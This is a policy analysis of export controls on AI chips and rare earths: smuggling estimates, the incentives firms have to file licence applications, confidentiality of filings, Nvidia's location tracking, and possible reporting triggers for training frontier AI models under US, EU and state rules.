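| CNAS: chips smuggled in 2024 | Probabilistic model using press reports and dealers' advertisements | 10,000 to several hundred thousand, median about 140,000 | Dealers had the stock they advertised |
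| Epoch AI: H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025 | Alleged diversions scaled up, blended with a model of the resale market | 290,000 to 1.6 million, median 660,000 | Investigators and reporters detected between 10% and 80% of diversion |
| Nanos and colleagues: restricted Nvidia chips in China by December 2026 | Factory shipments compared with known data centres, plus trade statistics | More than 1.5 gigawatts, with no upper limit | The count of data centres outside China is nearly complete |

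Epoch AI's estimate depends heavily on the detection rate it assumes. If 150,000 H100-equivalents from the alleged cases really reached China, and investigators and reporters found 80% of all diversion, the total would be about 190,000. At 25%, Epoch's middle value, it would be 600,000, and at 10% it would be 1.5 million. One of Epoch's footnotes puts the top of the range at 60% instead of 80%. Epoch chose the middle value partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, where it put detection at about 25% and 33%. Chip smuggling might be easier or harder to detect than tax evasion, and nobody has measured its detection rate.

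Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about 250,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the list of alleged diversions, and the quantities in both are unproven. Epoch allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China, but it treated the two cases as separate, with different suppliers. The December indictment alleges that Megaspeed's servers came partly through the same people at the same manufacturer as in the Super Micro case, so the list may count some chips twice, or Megaspeed may have received more than Epoch knew about.

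The trade statistics are the part of SemiAnalysis' evidence that outsiders can check. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Nanos and colleagues explain that China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was first sent, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. This mismatch doesn't show that the servers needed a licence, because the customs category also covers ordinary office servers, which don't. The price is better evidence, because servers coming through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for an ordinary server.

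SemiAnalysis puts the value visible in 2026 trade data at about $11 billion or more. Some of that could be lawful trade in H200s. If Grunewald's 40,000 H200s arrived eight to a server, they would have filled 5,000 servers, worth about $2 billion at $400,000 each. Most of the $11 billion would still be unexplained.

At the 1.5 kilowatts per H100 assumed in the Campinas example, 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million H100s. The total in H100-equivalents would be higher if many of the chips were Blackwells, which do more computing per watt. A million is above Epoch's median but within its range, and it covers an extra year of smuggling. The figures are compatible but not independent. Epoch took its assumptions about Chinese dealers from CNAS, and the newsletter ChinaTalk built its estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents on CNAS's figure for 2024. If CNAS misjudged the dealers, the Epoch and ChinaTalk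 estimates contain part of the same error.

Epoch's total leaves out computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Grunewald thinks smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

### How much to read into a missing filing

Regulators often have to make a decision about one firm rather than estimate a national total. Suppose BIS thinks, before checking a company's filings, that there is a 20% chance it has a large cluster, and then finds that it has filed nothing. If 70% of firms with large clusters file, and 2% of other firms file by mistake, how much should the lack of a filing reassure officials?

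Out of 1,000 such companies, 200 would have large clusters, of which 140 would file and 60 wouldn't. Of the 800 without large clusters, 16 would file by mistake and 784 wouldn't. That leaves 844 companies with no filing, 60 of which have large clusters. A missing filing therefore lowers the probability that a company has a large cluster from 20% to about 7%.

If only 30% of the firms with large clusters file, 140 of them don't, and those 140 are 15% of the 924 companies with no filing.

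| Share of cluster owners who file | Companies with no filing | Owners among them | Chance that a company with no filing has a large cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 804 | 20 | 2.5% |
| 70% | 844 | 60 | 7% |
| 30% | 924 | 140 | 15% |
| None | 984 | 200 | 20% |

In general, if *p* is the initial probability, *f* the share of owners who file and *m* the share of other firms that file by mistake, the probability after no filing is *p*(1 − *f*) divided by *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *m*). The last row of the table describes a cluster that the law doesn't require anyone to report. Before November, BIS could learn almost nothing from the lack of a filing about a Chinese customer in Malaysia.

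The average filing rate can also hide who isn't filing. Suppose that 150 of the 200 owners are ordinary companies, of which 90% file, and 50 are determined to evade the rules and never file. The average rate is 67.5%, but all 135 filers are ordinary companies, which worry officials least. The 65 owners who haven't filed include all 50 evaders, so evaders make up a quarter of all owners but more than three quarters of those BIS can't see.

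Officials can't estimate the filing rate by asking the firms that file, but they could compare the filings with a list from another source, such as electricity companies. If the filings list 60 large sites, the electricity records list 50, and 20 appear in both, then the filings cover 40% of the sites in the electricity records. If they cover the same share of all large sites, the total is about 150. This assumes that appearing on one list doesn't change a site's chance of appearing on the other. An operator who hides from BIS has probably tried to avoid attention elsewhere too, so the true total would be higher than 150.

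### What controls do to the count

Export controls also change what people buy and where. In July 2026 Z.ai, a Chinese developer on a US blacklist, was reported to have finished a one-gigawatt data centre using only Chinese chips and switched on part of it. James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, adds that the company runs several clusters of 10,000 chips with none from Nvidia. Because no chips were smuggled, smuggling investigations are no more likely than licence filings to reveal the site.

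American officials once had a chance of learning about a foreign company from its orders for American chips. If the company switches to a supplier in its own country, officials can't tell from the drop in orders whether it has changed suppliers or scaled back its plans. The export control may have slowed the company down, but it has also removed one way to measure by how much.

For now, the small supply of Chinese chips limits the loss. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory placed beside the processor, and China makes little of it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled memory. With Chinese memory alone, the figure could stay around 1% until 2028. But Nvidia sells to the whole world, so Huawei's share of Chinese computing must be well above 4%. Z.ai's gigawatt is a measure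 of electric power, and less efficient chips do less computing with it.

Purchases can also move to other countries. According to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand after the November rule, and some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. *Chinese smugglers turn to Europe as Nvidia ends shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) reports that smugglers are already looking elsewhere. The rule has been in force for less than three weeks, too short a time to tell how much trade has moved.

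BIS will soon have figures showing far fewer chips going to the listed countries. They won't measure smuggling, because shipments would also fall if honest operators gave up on new data centres and smugglers moved to Europe. A better measure would be the number of new, little-known companies placing large orders in places that don't require a licence.

### What evaders leave behind

One reasonable reply is that a smuggler who avoids a licence still leaves records, because servers cross borders, use electricity and cost money, and somebody writes each of these down.

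There is quite good evidence that export filings miss some shipments. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian customs figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The comparison can't show what the servers contained, but officials can use it to decide where to look. According to *64 Nvidia B300 servers routed through Japan for smuggling into China* (Morales, 2026), prosecutors in Taiwan say that 64 Nvidia servers were to reach China by way of Japan, and that the authorities stopped 56 of them because of problems with the paperwork. The other eight got through. The report gives a total of 74 servers that reached China, so the authorities stopped fewer than half.

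Epoch AI also argues that detecting smuggling is easier than intercepting it, because catching a repeat offender once can expose every earlier sale. The Super Micro investigation, for example, uncovered purchases going back to 2024.

But investigators usually find these records late. The government opened its Megaspeed investigation in 2024 but did not bring charges mentioning the company until December 2026. Chips that China received in the meantime could have trained several generations of models. A clue may also lead nowhere. Epoch cites a broker who described a $120 million order big enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia, but Epoch still counts the 2,400 chips as smuggled.

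Large shipments also leave more evidence than small ones. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 dealers selling banned chips online, many of them offering a few dozen a month. Sales that small won't show up in a country's trade figures. This gap matters less to a government concerned with the largest models, because a buyer who collects thousands of chips from small dealers still has to put them in a building with a very large power supply.

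This kind of evidence is most useful alongside the filings. Of the 844 companies with no filing, 60 have large clusters. If 80% of companies with large clusters have an unusually big electricity contract and only 8% of the others do, about 48 of the 60 would have one, and so would about 63 of the other 784. An official who checked the contracts would be left with 111 companies, few enough to visit, of which 43% have a large cluster.

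## Keeping the trust of those who must file

Sending an inspector to each of 111 companies is expensive, so a government would much rather have the owners of large clusters file without a visit. Whether the owners do so depends partly on how they expect officials to use the information.

### When filing pays

A company that thinks only about money gains by filing when

*c* + *rV* + *L* < *pF*

An exporter's expected cost of filing is the cost of preparing the documents (*c*), plus the added risk of refusal (*r*) times the value of the sale (*V*), plus the expected loss from a leak (*L*). If it ships without filing, its expected loss is the chance that officials catch it (*p*) times the penalty (*F*).

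Suppose a sale is worth $10 million, the paperwork costs $0.1 million and the expected loss from leaks is $0.2 million. A company that ships without filing has a 10% chance of a $20 million penalty, an expected loss of $2 million. If the company sees a 30% risk of refusal, filing has an expected cost of $3.3 million (0.1 + 3 + 0.2), so it does better not to file. At a 5% risk, filing costs $0.8 million and is the cheaper choice. The two are equal at a 17% risk.

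| Case | Cost of filing ($ million) | Expected penalty for not filing ($ million) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% risk of refusal | 3.3 | 2 | Don't file |
| 5% risk of refusal | 0.8 | 2 | File |
| 5% risk, but a leak loss of 1.5 | 2.1 | 2 | Don't file |
| 30% risk, but a 20% chance of being caught | 3.3 | 4 | File |

Secrecy has the most effect on whether harmless companies file. The company with a 5% risk of refusal would stop filing if its expected loss from leaks rose above $1.4 million. The company with a 30% risk wouldn't file even if leaks were impossible, because the risk of refusal alone costs it $3 million. Better protection of filings can therefore help keep harmless companies filing, but it won't bring in the buyers that worry officials most.

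The model leaves out companies that obey the law without doing this calculation, which is most of them, and those that expect a refusal and give up the sale. It should also use the profit from a sale instead of the price. If a $10 million sale earns $2 million in profit, a 30% risk of refusal costs only $0.6 million on average, and filing is cheaper. The company's fine also doesn't capture the risk that managers go to prison. Finally, the company has to guess *p*, which nobody has measured for chip smuggling.

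Delay is missing too. If a slow review cost the low-risk company more than $1.2 million, it would lose its financial reason to file.

The largest omission is the foreign buyer. The seller usually pays the penalty, but many of the secrets in the filing belong to the buyer. A buyer weighs the harm of disclosing them against the difficulty of finding another supplier, so a government can ask for almost any information when its companies are the only suppliers.

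### Filing for rare earths

China is close to that position with rare earths, a group of 17 metals. It refines about 90% of the world's supply, according to Zhou (2026), in a briefing for the law firm Taylor Wessing. In April 2025 its Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) began requiring export licences for seven of them. Two of the seven, dysprosium and terbium, help magnets in car motors, wind turbines and missiles keep working at high temperatures.

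On paper, the ministry asks for much the same information as BIS. MOFCOM's *Export Licence for Dual-Use Items and Technologies Application Form* has fields for the consignee, end user, specification, quantity and unit price. The *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls for Dual-Use* (2024), issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, also requires the contract, a technical description or test report, and documents certifying the end user and end use. The importer and end user must sign statements that the purpose isn't military, according to the Canadian Trade Commissioner Service's guide *Navigating China's export control license application*. The ministry has 45 working days to decide, not counting time spent consulting experts or inspecting the end user.

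After the sale, the exporter must report the shipment, arrival, installation and use of the goods. That would give Chinese officials follow-up information that American licence applications for AI chips mostly lack, at least if exporters know what their customers do.

Foreign companies say the ministry asks for much more than the form suggests. Vietnam Agriculture's *China demands sensitive information for rare earth exports, companies warn* (2025), a reprint of a Financial Times report, describes requests for data on operations, workforce and production, and for confidential customer lists. B&C Speakers, an Italian maker of concert loudspeakers, sent photographs and a video of its production line, the names of its customers, and some orders with the names blurred. Its supply chain director said the ministry would otherwise have put its papers aside. By June the company had approval for two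 orders and was waiting on a third.

Frank Eckard, who runs the German magnet maker Magnosphere, saw the licences as a way for China to get information "officially" instead of "trying to steal it". This was a suspicion, and the report gives no example of a stolen design. But a company decides what to file based on what it fears, and Eckard's fear was reasonable because his Chinese competitors depend on the same ministry.

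Confidential information could also leak before it reaches the ministry. Zhou explains that only the Chinese exporter can apply, so the European customer gives its end-use declarations and technical specifications to its supplier. The supplier may compete with the customer or sell to its competitors. A government can remove this risk cheaply by letting the buyer send its confidential attachments directly to the licensing office.

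### What Beijing wants to know

A ministry spokesman said in June 2025 that it controls these metals because they have both military and civilian uses, and that officials were taking other countries' civilian needs fully into account, according to China Services Info. In October the ministry added that it was protecting world peace and meeting its non-proliferation duties.

*China and Rare Earth Supply Chains* (Sanderson, 2026), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that Beijing also wants "full control and visibility" over production and exports of certain rare earths. German carmakers had to supply a letter with each batch of magnets promising not to use them for military purposes. Sanderson argues that licence applications are giving China unprecedented insight into Western dependence on its materials, while Western companies don't fully understand their own supply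 chains. Bloomberg's *German Firms Hand Over Secrets That China Could Use for Leverage* (2025) reported that the German government had no comparable information about its own companies.

The evidence that China gained information through licensing is stronger than the evidence that it intended to. Sanderson interviewed people in the industry and British officials, but no Chinese officials, so the motive is inferred from the rules and their effects. Any government that wants to keep magnets out of missiles has to ask who is using them. Even B&C's video has an innocent explanation, since it shows that a loudspeaker factory exists and costs much less than sending an inspector. Customer lists are harder to explain, because although they help an official judge whether a buyer is genuine, they also show which other companies would suffer if the buyer's supplies stopped.

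Sanderson's study also points to an industrial motive. China exported more finished magnets in 2025 than in 2024, but less of the seven controlled elements, and its dysprosium oxide exports dropped to zero in May. Foreign magnet makers need those materials to compete. The licences can serve all of these purposes at once, and a buyer filling in the forms can't tell which one the official has in mind.

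British companies suffered more from delay than from refusal. Their imports of permanent magnets fell from over 100 tonnes in June 2024 to 59 tonnes in June 2025, then recovered. A company that keeps only a few weeks' stock may be willing to disclose almost anything to restart a production line.

### Fewer forms for known customers

In December 2025 the ministry confirmed that it had begun granting general licences, which last up to three years and cover repeated shipments to one or more end users. Ji and Wong reported in *China confirms issuing of first general licences for rare earth exports* that the ministry disclosed neither the terms nor the number issued. The regulation reserves these licences for exporters with a working compliance system, a record of exports and fairly stable customers. Applicants must describe their sales channels and end users. The ministry therefore gets fewer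 documents but a better description of the whole trading relationship, much as BIS does when it approves a data centre in advance.

A general licence also helps a company that worries about leaks, because the company discloses its business once instead of with every order. The State Council's rules let the ministry revoke the licence, so the company still has a reason to report accurately.

The ministry said that month that it had consistently approved compliant civilian applications in good time, according to *Ministry*, a China Daily article (Wang, 2025). The article also reports a survey of European companies in China, in which 36% of respondents planned to work with suppliers to develop capacity outside the country. Zhou adds that the ministry has offered a "green channel" for exports to the European Union, though its effect on waiting times was still unclear in April 2026.

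Beijing has also linked its approvals to what it wants from other governments. In October 2026 the ministry said it would keep easing rare-earth licensing for the European Union and hoped for help in return with licensing cases that matter to China, according to Xinhua's *China willing to promote trade in dual-use items with EU* (2026). That makes it harder for European applicants to believe that officials will judge them only on their own conduct.

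### After 10 November 2026

The October 2025 controls went much further than the April ones, covering five more rare earths and foreign-made products in which certain Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1% of the value. A foreign company exporting such goods from one country to another would have needed a Chinese licence. According to a translation by CSET, it would have applied directly to the ministry, and the Chinese version of its documents would have been the definitive one.

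Beijing suspended these rules for a year, until 10 November 2026, as part of a deal with Washington. On 9 November the ministry extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 and gave no other details (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)). The United States has suspended its Affiliates Rule until the same date. The licences for the original seven elements remain in force (Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026)). China has separately extended to 27 January its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but it still bars dual-use exports to American military users (Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026)).

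A two-month extension does little to help companies plan. A Vietnamese factory that uses Chinese magnet technology doesn't know whether it will have to describe its customers to a foreign government in January.

Companies also have to consider what happens to those who fall out with Beijing. In February 2026, during a dispute over Taiwan, the ministry barred dual-use exports to 20 Japanese companies and put another 20 on a watch list. In June it barred them to ten American companies, including MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, according to S&P Global's *China's tougher rare earths rules put pressure on supply* (2026). A month later it barred them to 14 European organisations, including the arms maker Rheinmetall, just after the European Union sanctioned Chinese companies (Shanghai Metals Market, *China Puts EU Entities in Export Control Watchlist, Targeting Rare-Earth Supply Chains*, 2026).

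The ministry could have found most of these names in a newspaper, so the lists are not evidence that it used licence files to choose them. The files would be more useful for deciding which shipments to hold up. An official who has read a carmaker's applications may know which motor uses the magnets, who makes it and how much stock the factory needs.

China has so far collected this information without much trust because buyers couldn't go elsewhere, but they are now trying to. Sanderson reports that the US government has committed almost $3 billion to rare-earth companies, and that planned American capacity for the main type of magnet is as much as 50,000 tonnes a year, compared with current imports of about 3,000. Some of those plants may never open, and those that do may still need Chinese dysprosium. But MOFCOM will learn nothing from its licences about any plant that manages without Chinese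 materials.

### What American law keeps secret

B&C's video is worth comparing with the US government's own demands. Under the January 2026 chip rule, a Chinese data centre has to let an American seller tell BIS about the centre's security, how it identifies customers and some of the companies that will rent its chips.

Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, BIS must withhold licence applications, classification requests and required reports from the public, even when someone files a freedom of information request. The Commerce Secretary can release them only after deciding that this is in the national interest. The Wisconsin Project sued for licensing records, and the D.C. Circuit sided with the Commerce Department in *WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM* (2003). This secrecy reassures exporters, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to check how officials decide.

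The law keeps export filings secret mainly to protect companies from their competitors. Congress wrote the earlier version in 1979, after a court ruled that the filings had no special protection from public requests. Members worried that rivals would learn customers' names and prices. In 1981 a government lawyer asked whether Commerce could routinely pass the filings to law enforcement and intelligence agencies. The Department of Justice's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* (1981) concluded that it could, because the ban applied only to public disclosure. The agencies receiving the filings had to keep them equally secret.

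The 2018 law is a little stricter because it has a case-by-case rule for agencies without an enforcement role, though it doesn't define what counts as a good reason. A 2010 presidential order, published by GovInfo, set up a centre to coordinate export enforcement, whose jobs include acting as a "conduit" between law enforcement and the intelligence agencies.

The chair or senior minority member of a relevant congressional committee may ask for any filing, but the committee may publish confidential details only if the full committee decides that secrecy is against the national interest. The 2025 transparency law makes delivery to Congress automatic but, as Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* explains, gives it no new right to information. The first yearly list was due in August 2026. A trade lawyer quoted by Export Compliance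 Daily warned that a company might be able to sue over a leak, but its reputation would already have suffered.

That remark suggests how to estimate *L*. A penalty for the leaker doesn't compensate the company, so *L* depends on how many people hold a copy and how much harm the contents could do. Giving two committees a yearly list of applicants, buyers and values means more people hold a copy, but leaking it would do less damage than leaking a set of production drawings.

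### Nvidia and the alleged back doors

A buyer may also suspect that the product sends information to a foreign government. On 31 July 2025 the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company sold there. The regulator demanded that Nvidia explain "backdoor safety risks" and provide supporting documents, according to Fortune (2025). A back door is a hidden way into a device that its owner hasn't approved.

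The regulator relied on American sources, saying that members of Congress wanted exported chips to have tracking functions and that American AI experts had described Nvidia's location and remote shutdown technology as mature (TRT World (2025)). According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, it said the chips' security problems had been "exposed" but described no specific flaw. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors that would give anyone remote access or control.

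Nvidia's denial is plausible. Location checks only require a chip to prove its identity to a distant server, which doesn't let the server read the chip's data or switch it off. China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, which gave the regulator another reason to raise doubts about an American one. Still, the Chip Security Act was only a bill at the time, and its proposal to collect information was enough to put Nvidia under suspicion. The company couldn't easily prove that a hidden function didn't exist. Buyers who remember that Lotus once gave the NSA part of every key in an export product will not accept a company's word.

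Nvidia now collects chip locations. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its previously optional monitoring software. The software identifies each chip and shows where it is, and it already covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors, according to 박 (2026), in *엔비디아, 中 AI칩 우회로 차단…"위치 확인 의무화"*, a Korean news report. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites.

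Software that customers know about is easier to trust than a tracker hidden in a crate. Customers can test what the software sends and limit its access to the rest of their network. Nvidia should let them inspect the code, and its contracts should state who receives the location data. Customers should assume that Commerce will see some of that data, since the department has already obtained Nvidia's sales records in the Megaspeed case.

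### Promises a government can make

A government can limit by law how officials use filings. It might let them use a filing to decide a licence or prosecute an export offence, but not to help a domestic competitor, collect taxes or win a trade dispute. American law already contains some such limits. An individual who claims the right against self-incrimination must still answer BIS's questions, but prosecutors generally can't use the answers against them. Separate, stricter statutes cover census and tax records.

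American companies can go to court if the government breaks its promise. Foreign buyers have less reason to rely on it, because the legislature that made it can withdraw it in a crisis. In 1942 Congress lifted the secrecy of census records for the duration of the war, and the Census Bureau later gave the Secret Service names of people of Japanese ancestry in Washington, D.C. Foreigners could check a ban on using licences in trade disputes more easily than most limits, because they would notice if refusals rose whenever tariffs did. Neither the United States nor China could convincingly promise such a ban today, because both are suspending and extending export rules as part of trade talks.

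Separating regulators from intelligence staff would answer the fear that a licensing office is a front for spies. The United States can't credibly claim to have done this, because its rules require exporters to send encryption filings to Fort Meade, where the National Security Agency is based. Britain says openly that GCHQ advises on applications, and China's regulation directs departments to strengthen information sharing. A buyer in Brazil or Malaysia cannot see whether officials respect an internal boundary, so it would put almost no trust in a promise of separation.

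Companies would find a notice requirement more believable than a separation they can't see. Under the American law that implements the chemical weapons treaty, officials who want to disclose a company's confidential information in the national interest must first notify the company, unless notice would harm national security or law enforcement (U.S. Code's *Confidentiality of information*). That exception is broad, but a company that receives some notices knows that the system works at least part of the time.

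Deleting records by a set date limits the damage from a leak or a change of government. China requires exporters to keep their contracts, invoices and letters for at least five years, but its dual-use regulation sets no date by which the ministry must destroy its own copies. Deleting records too early can destroy evidence, though. UN inspectors exposed Iraq's anthrax programme partly with six-year-old sales records, which a five-year limit would have destroyed. A sensible rule would require officials to delete drawings, prices, photographs and customer lists a year or two after the licence ends, but keep the item, quantity and recipient on file for much longer. Foreign buyers can't confirm that officials have deleted every copy, so they have little reason to trust the promise without an auditor.

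For a domestic company, an outside audit is the best of these promises. GAO has a legal right to see licensing information and may not publish confidential details. If BIS's systems log access to files, GAO could check who opened each one and whether they had a reason. A Chinese or Brazilian buyer would find an international body more convincing, because GAO is part of the American government. The chemical weapons treaty has such a body, a technical secretariat that receives information about companies from member states, but one for chips would need the agreement of governments that currently use export controls against each other.

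Because none of these promises is fully credible abroad, the strongest protection is to collect less. The Chinese ministry accepted some of B&C's orders with the names blurred. China's rules also allow it to require end-use documents certified by the buyer's own government, and Canada's trade service offers to help with them. If such a certificate replaced the customer list, the buyer would disclose its secrets only to its own government. The exporting government would see less and would have to trust the buyer's government, so this approach suits close allies better than countries where diversion is common.

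### The case for sharing widely

Intelligence and enforcement staff have a strong argument against all these limits. In the 1980s the Defense Department's specialists, who were best able to recognise the danger, could not see Commerce's files on Iraq's biological purchases. Limits on use also require officials to know in advance what a filing will be useful for, and nobody who sold growth medium in 1988 expected the invoices to become evidence about weapons.

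The model supports part of this argument. With a $20 million penalty, each percentage point added to the chance of detection raises the expected cost of evasion by $0.2 million. If wider sharing raised that chance from 10% to 15% and the expected leak loss from $0.2 million to $0.7 million, the low-risk company would expect to lose $1.3 million by filing and $3 million by evading, so it would have a stronger reason to file than before. The company with a 30% risk of refusal would still prefer to evade, but by a smaller margin.

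Sharing license files with more agencies increases the expected losses from leaks, and it has no benefit if it doesn't catch more people. Even the departments that review applications can't easily open all the files, so giving copies to more agencies might add readers without adding anyone who has the time or skill to connect the records. Foreign buyers bear the greater losses from leaks but gain nothing from better detection of other people's smuggling, and they will switch suppliers once switching costs less than staying.

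Sharing with allies has the same trade-off but a clearer benefit, since no one country sees all the orders of a buyer who splits them among five. A separate provision of the U.S. Code lets the responsible Secretary give confidential information to an ally or partner, but only as far as national security requires and subject to secrecy rules. A similar clause for export licences could cover the buyer's name, address and owners, the item and the quantity, which an analyst needs to add up orders. Corbel's price of $1,900 a gauge and its customer's list of deposition chambers could stay at BIS unless an investigator gave a written reason for wanting them.

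## Designing a comparable rule for AI

Corbel needed a licence because it was exporting pressure gauges from Ohio. An AI company can train a model in Virginia and sell the model's answers worldwide without exporting anything on a control list. A rule requiring AI companies to file the kind of information Corbel did must therefore first define the event that triggers a filing. It must then specify who files, when, with which office, and whether the company has to wait for permission.

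### Four possible triggers

| Trigger | How officials could check it | When they would learn of it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips held | Count them, or compare the site's power supply | Before training | Doesn't show what the chips are doing |
| Computing power used in training | Multiply chips by speed by time to get a ceiling | Before or during training | Developers need less of it each year |
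| A model's abilities | Test the finished model | After training | Depends on how hard the tester tries |
| Transfer of weights | Compare the sender's and recipient's records | At the transfer | Nobody files for a published or stolen copy |

Chips are the easiest to verify. An inspector can count them, and the owner has them before training starts. But 30,000 chips might be training a new model or running an old one for its users.

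The amount of computation used in training is closer to what officials want to know. Developers measure it in operations, each a single addition or multiplication. They set a "compute budget" before they begin, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, so they know then whether they will cross a threshold. Officials can't watch the operations, but they can calculate the maximum. If a company has *N* chips that can each do *s* operations a second, it can do at most *N* × *s* × *t* operations in *t* seconds. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the true figure may be less than half the maximum. Officials could use this calculation to detect a claim of more computation than the chips could have done, but not to show that a company has understated its total.

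Governments care most about what a model can do, such as whether it could help an amateur make a pathogen. But nobody can test a model before it exists, and a company that tests carelessly will find less to report. It therefore makes more sense to ask about a model's abilities on the form than to use them to decide who must file.

The transfer of weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, looks most like an ordinary export because it has an item, a sender and a recipient. But the item is a computer file, so someone with access can copy it without anything going missing.

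### The 2025 control on weights

BIS tried the weights trigger in the Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which created a control-list entry, 4E091, for the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The bureau thought it pointless to control the weights of models trained with less, because companies around the world already stored them. It called training compute a reasonable proxy for performance and promised to consider better measures if any appeared.

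BIS would have presumed that it should refuse licenses for most destinations. It argued that a terrorist group that obtained the weights might have the model's full abilities permanently, and that nobody could stop further copying. The control also covered weights that foreign companies produced on chips subject to US rules. A French developer that trained a covered model on Nvidia chips in Paris would have needed US permission to send the weights to a Brazilian company.

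Companies could avoid applying for a licence in several ways. Published weights were exempt, as were unpublished models no more capable than the best published one. Each strong model that a Chinese company published could therefore have freed some American models from the control. Companies from the United States and 18 partner countries could store weights in most of the world under a licence exception if the site met security standards. The regulatory text, listed in the AGORA database of AI laws as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), required certificates and reports from companies that used this exception for chips, but not from those that used it for weights.

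The government would therefore have learned very little from the control. American developers storing weights in secure data centres abroad had nothing to file, and companies that expected a refusal had little reason to apply. Under the BIS rule, cloud companies that helped a customer from outside the partner countries train a controlled model were to find out whether the customer planned to export the weights, but the answers would have stayed in the cloud companies' files.

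The exemption also meant that BIS could refuse a company a licence to sell a model to one customer but couldn't stop it from publishing the weights for everyone. Few companies would give away a model that cost them hundreds of millions of dollars.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but the Bureau of Industry and Security abandoned the rule that month, so no company had to apply for a license. A version meant to gather information would have required companies to file a short notice whenever they stored controlled weights at a new foreign site, giving the address, the owner and the security arrangements.

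### The 2024 proposal on training runs

Four months before the Diffusion Rule, BIS proposed a reporting requirement that was triggered by computing power and did not require companies to seek permission. The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) relies on the Defense Production Act, which lets the President demand information about American industry's capacity to support national defence. BIS argued that the armed forces and their suppliers would depend on AI models and needed to know which ones were available, reliable and secure.

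An American company would have had to notify BIS if it did either of two things, or planned to within six months:

- train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; or
- acquire a cluster of chips that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, with links between machines faster than 300 gigabits a second.

Companies would have notified BIS by quarterly email. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover the company's training plans, who owned and held the weights, how the company protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. BIS was particularly interested in biological weapons, software attacks and models that could copy themselves.

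The proposal would also have required a company to report in each of the seven quarters after its first notification, even if only to confirm that it had no further activity to declare. This would partly address the problem of missing filings, because a company hiding a training run would have to make a false statement. BIS expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies, few enough for an official to call any that missed a filing.

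The proposal's cluster threshold doesn't specify a bit length, so 10²⁰ operations a second could mean 101,000 H100s working on 16-bit numbers or about 50,500 working on 8-bit numbers. TPP avoids this problem because it takes bit length into account. At 16 bits, 10²⁰ operations a second is a TPP of 1.6 billion, which is 133 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule on remote access.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already collected some of this information through a compulsory survey of selected companies in January 2024, but it never made the quarterly reports compulsory. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, and a register of federal rules still lists no final version of the bureau's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

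### Who files, when and with whom

Other governments, and two American states, have since adopted reporting duties that don't depend on exports.

| Route | Who files | When | With whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers that sell in the EU, above 10²⁵ operations | Within two weeks of knowing they will cross the threshold | European Commission |
| California's frontier-AI law | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | At release, every three months, and after serious incidents | The public and the state's Office of Emergency Services |
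| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers above a similar threshold | Within 72 hours of determining that a safety incident has occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| White House accord | Nobody; six companies made voluntary commitments | No filing date | The companies' own boards |

None of these requires a company to get permission before training.

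The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to a register of who is building large models. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the Commission even if it intends to publish the weights. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. It must also test the model, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The Commission has to publish a list of these models, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that don't comply. The main gap is models that a company uses only internally and never puts on the European market.

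California's law, in force since January 2026, covers internal use better. The largest developers must send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But they don't have to tell the state when they begin a training run, so officials may first hear of a model when its developer publishes a safety report at release.

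The United States has no equivalent federal law. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

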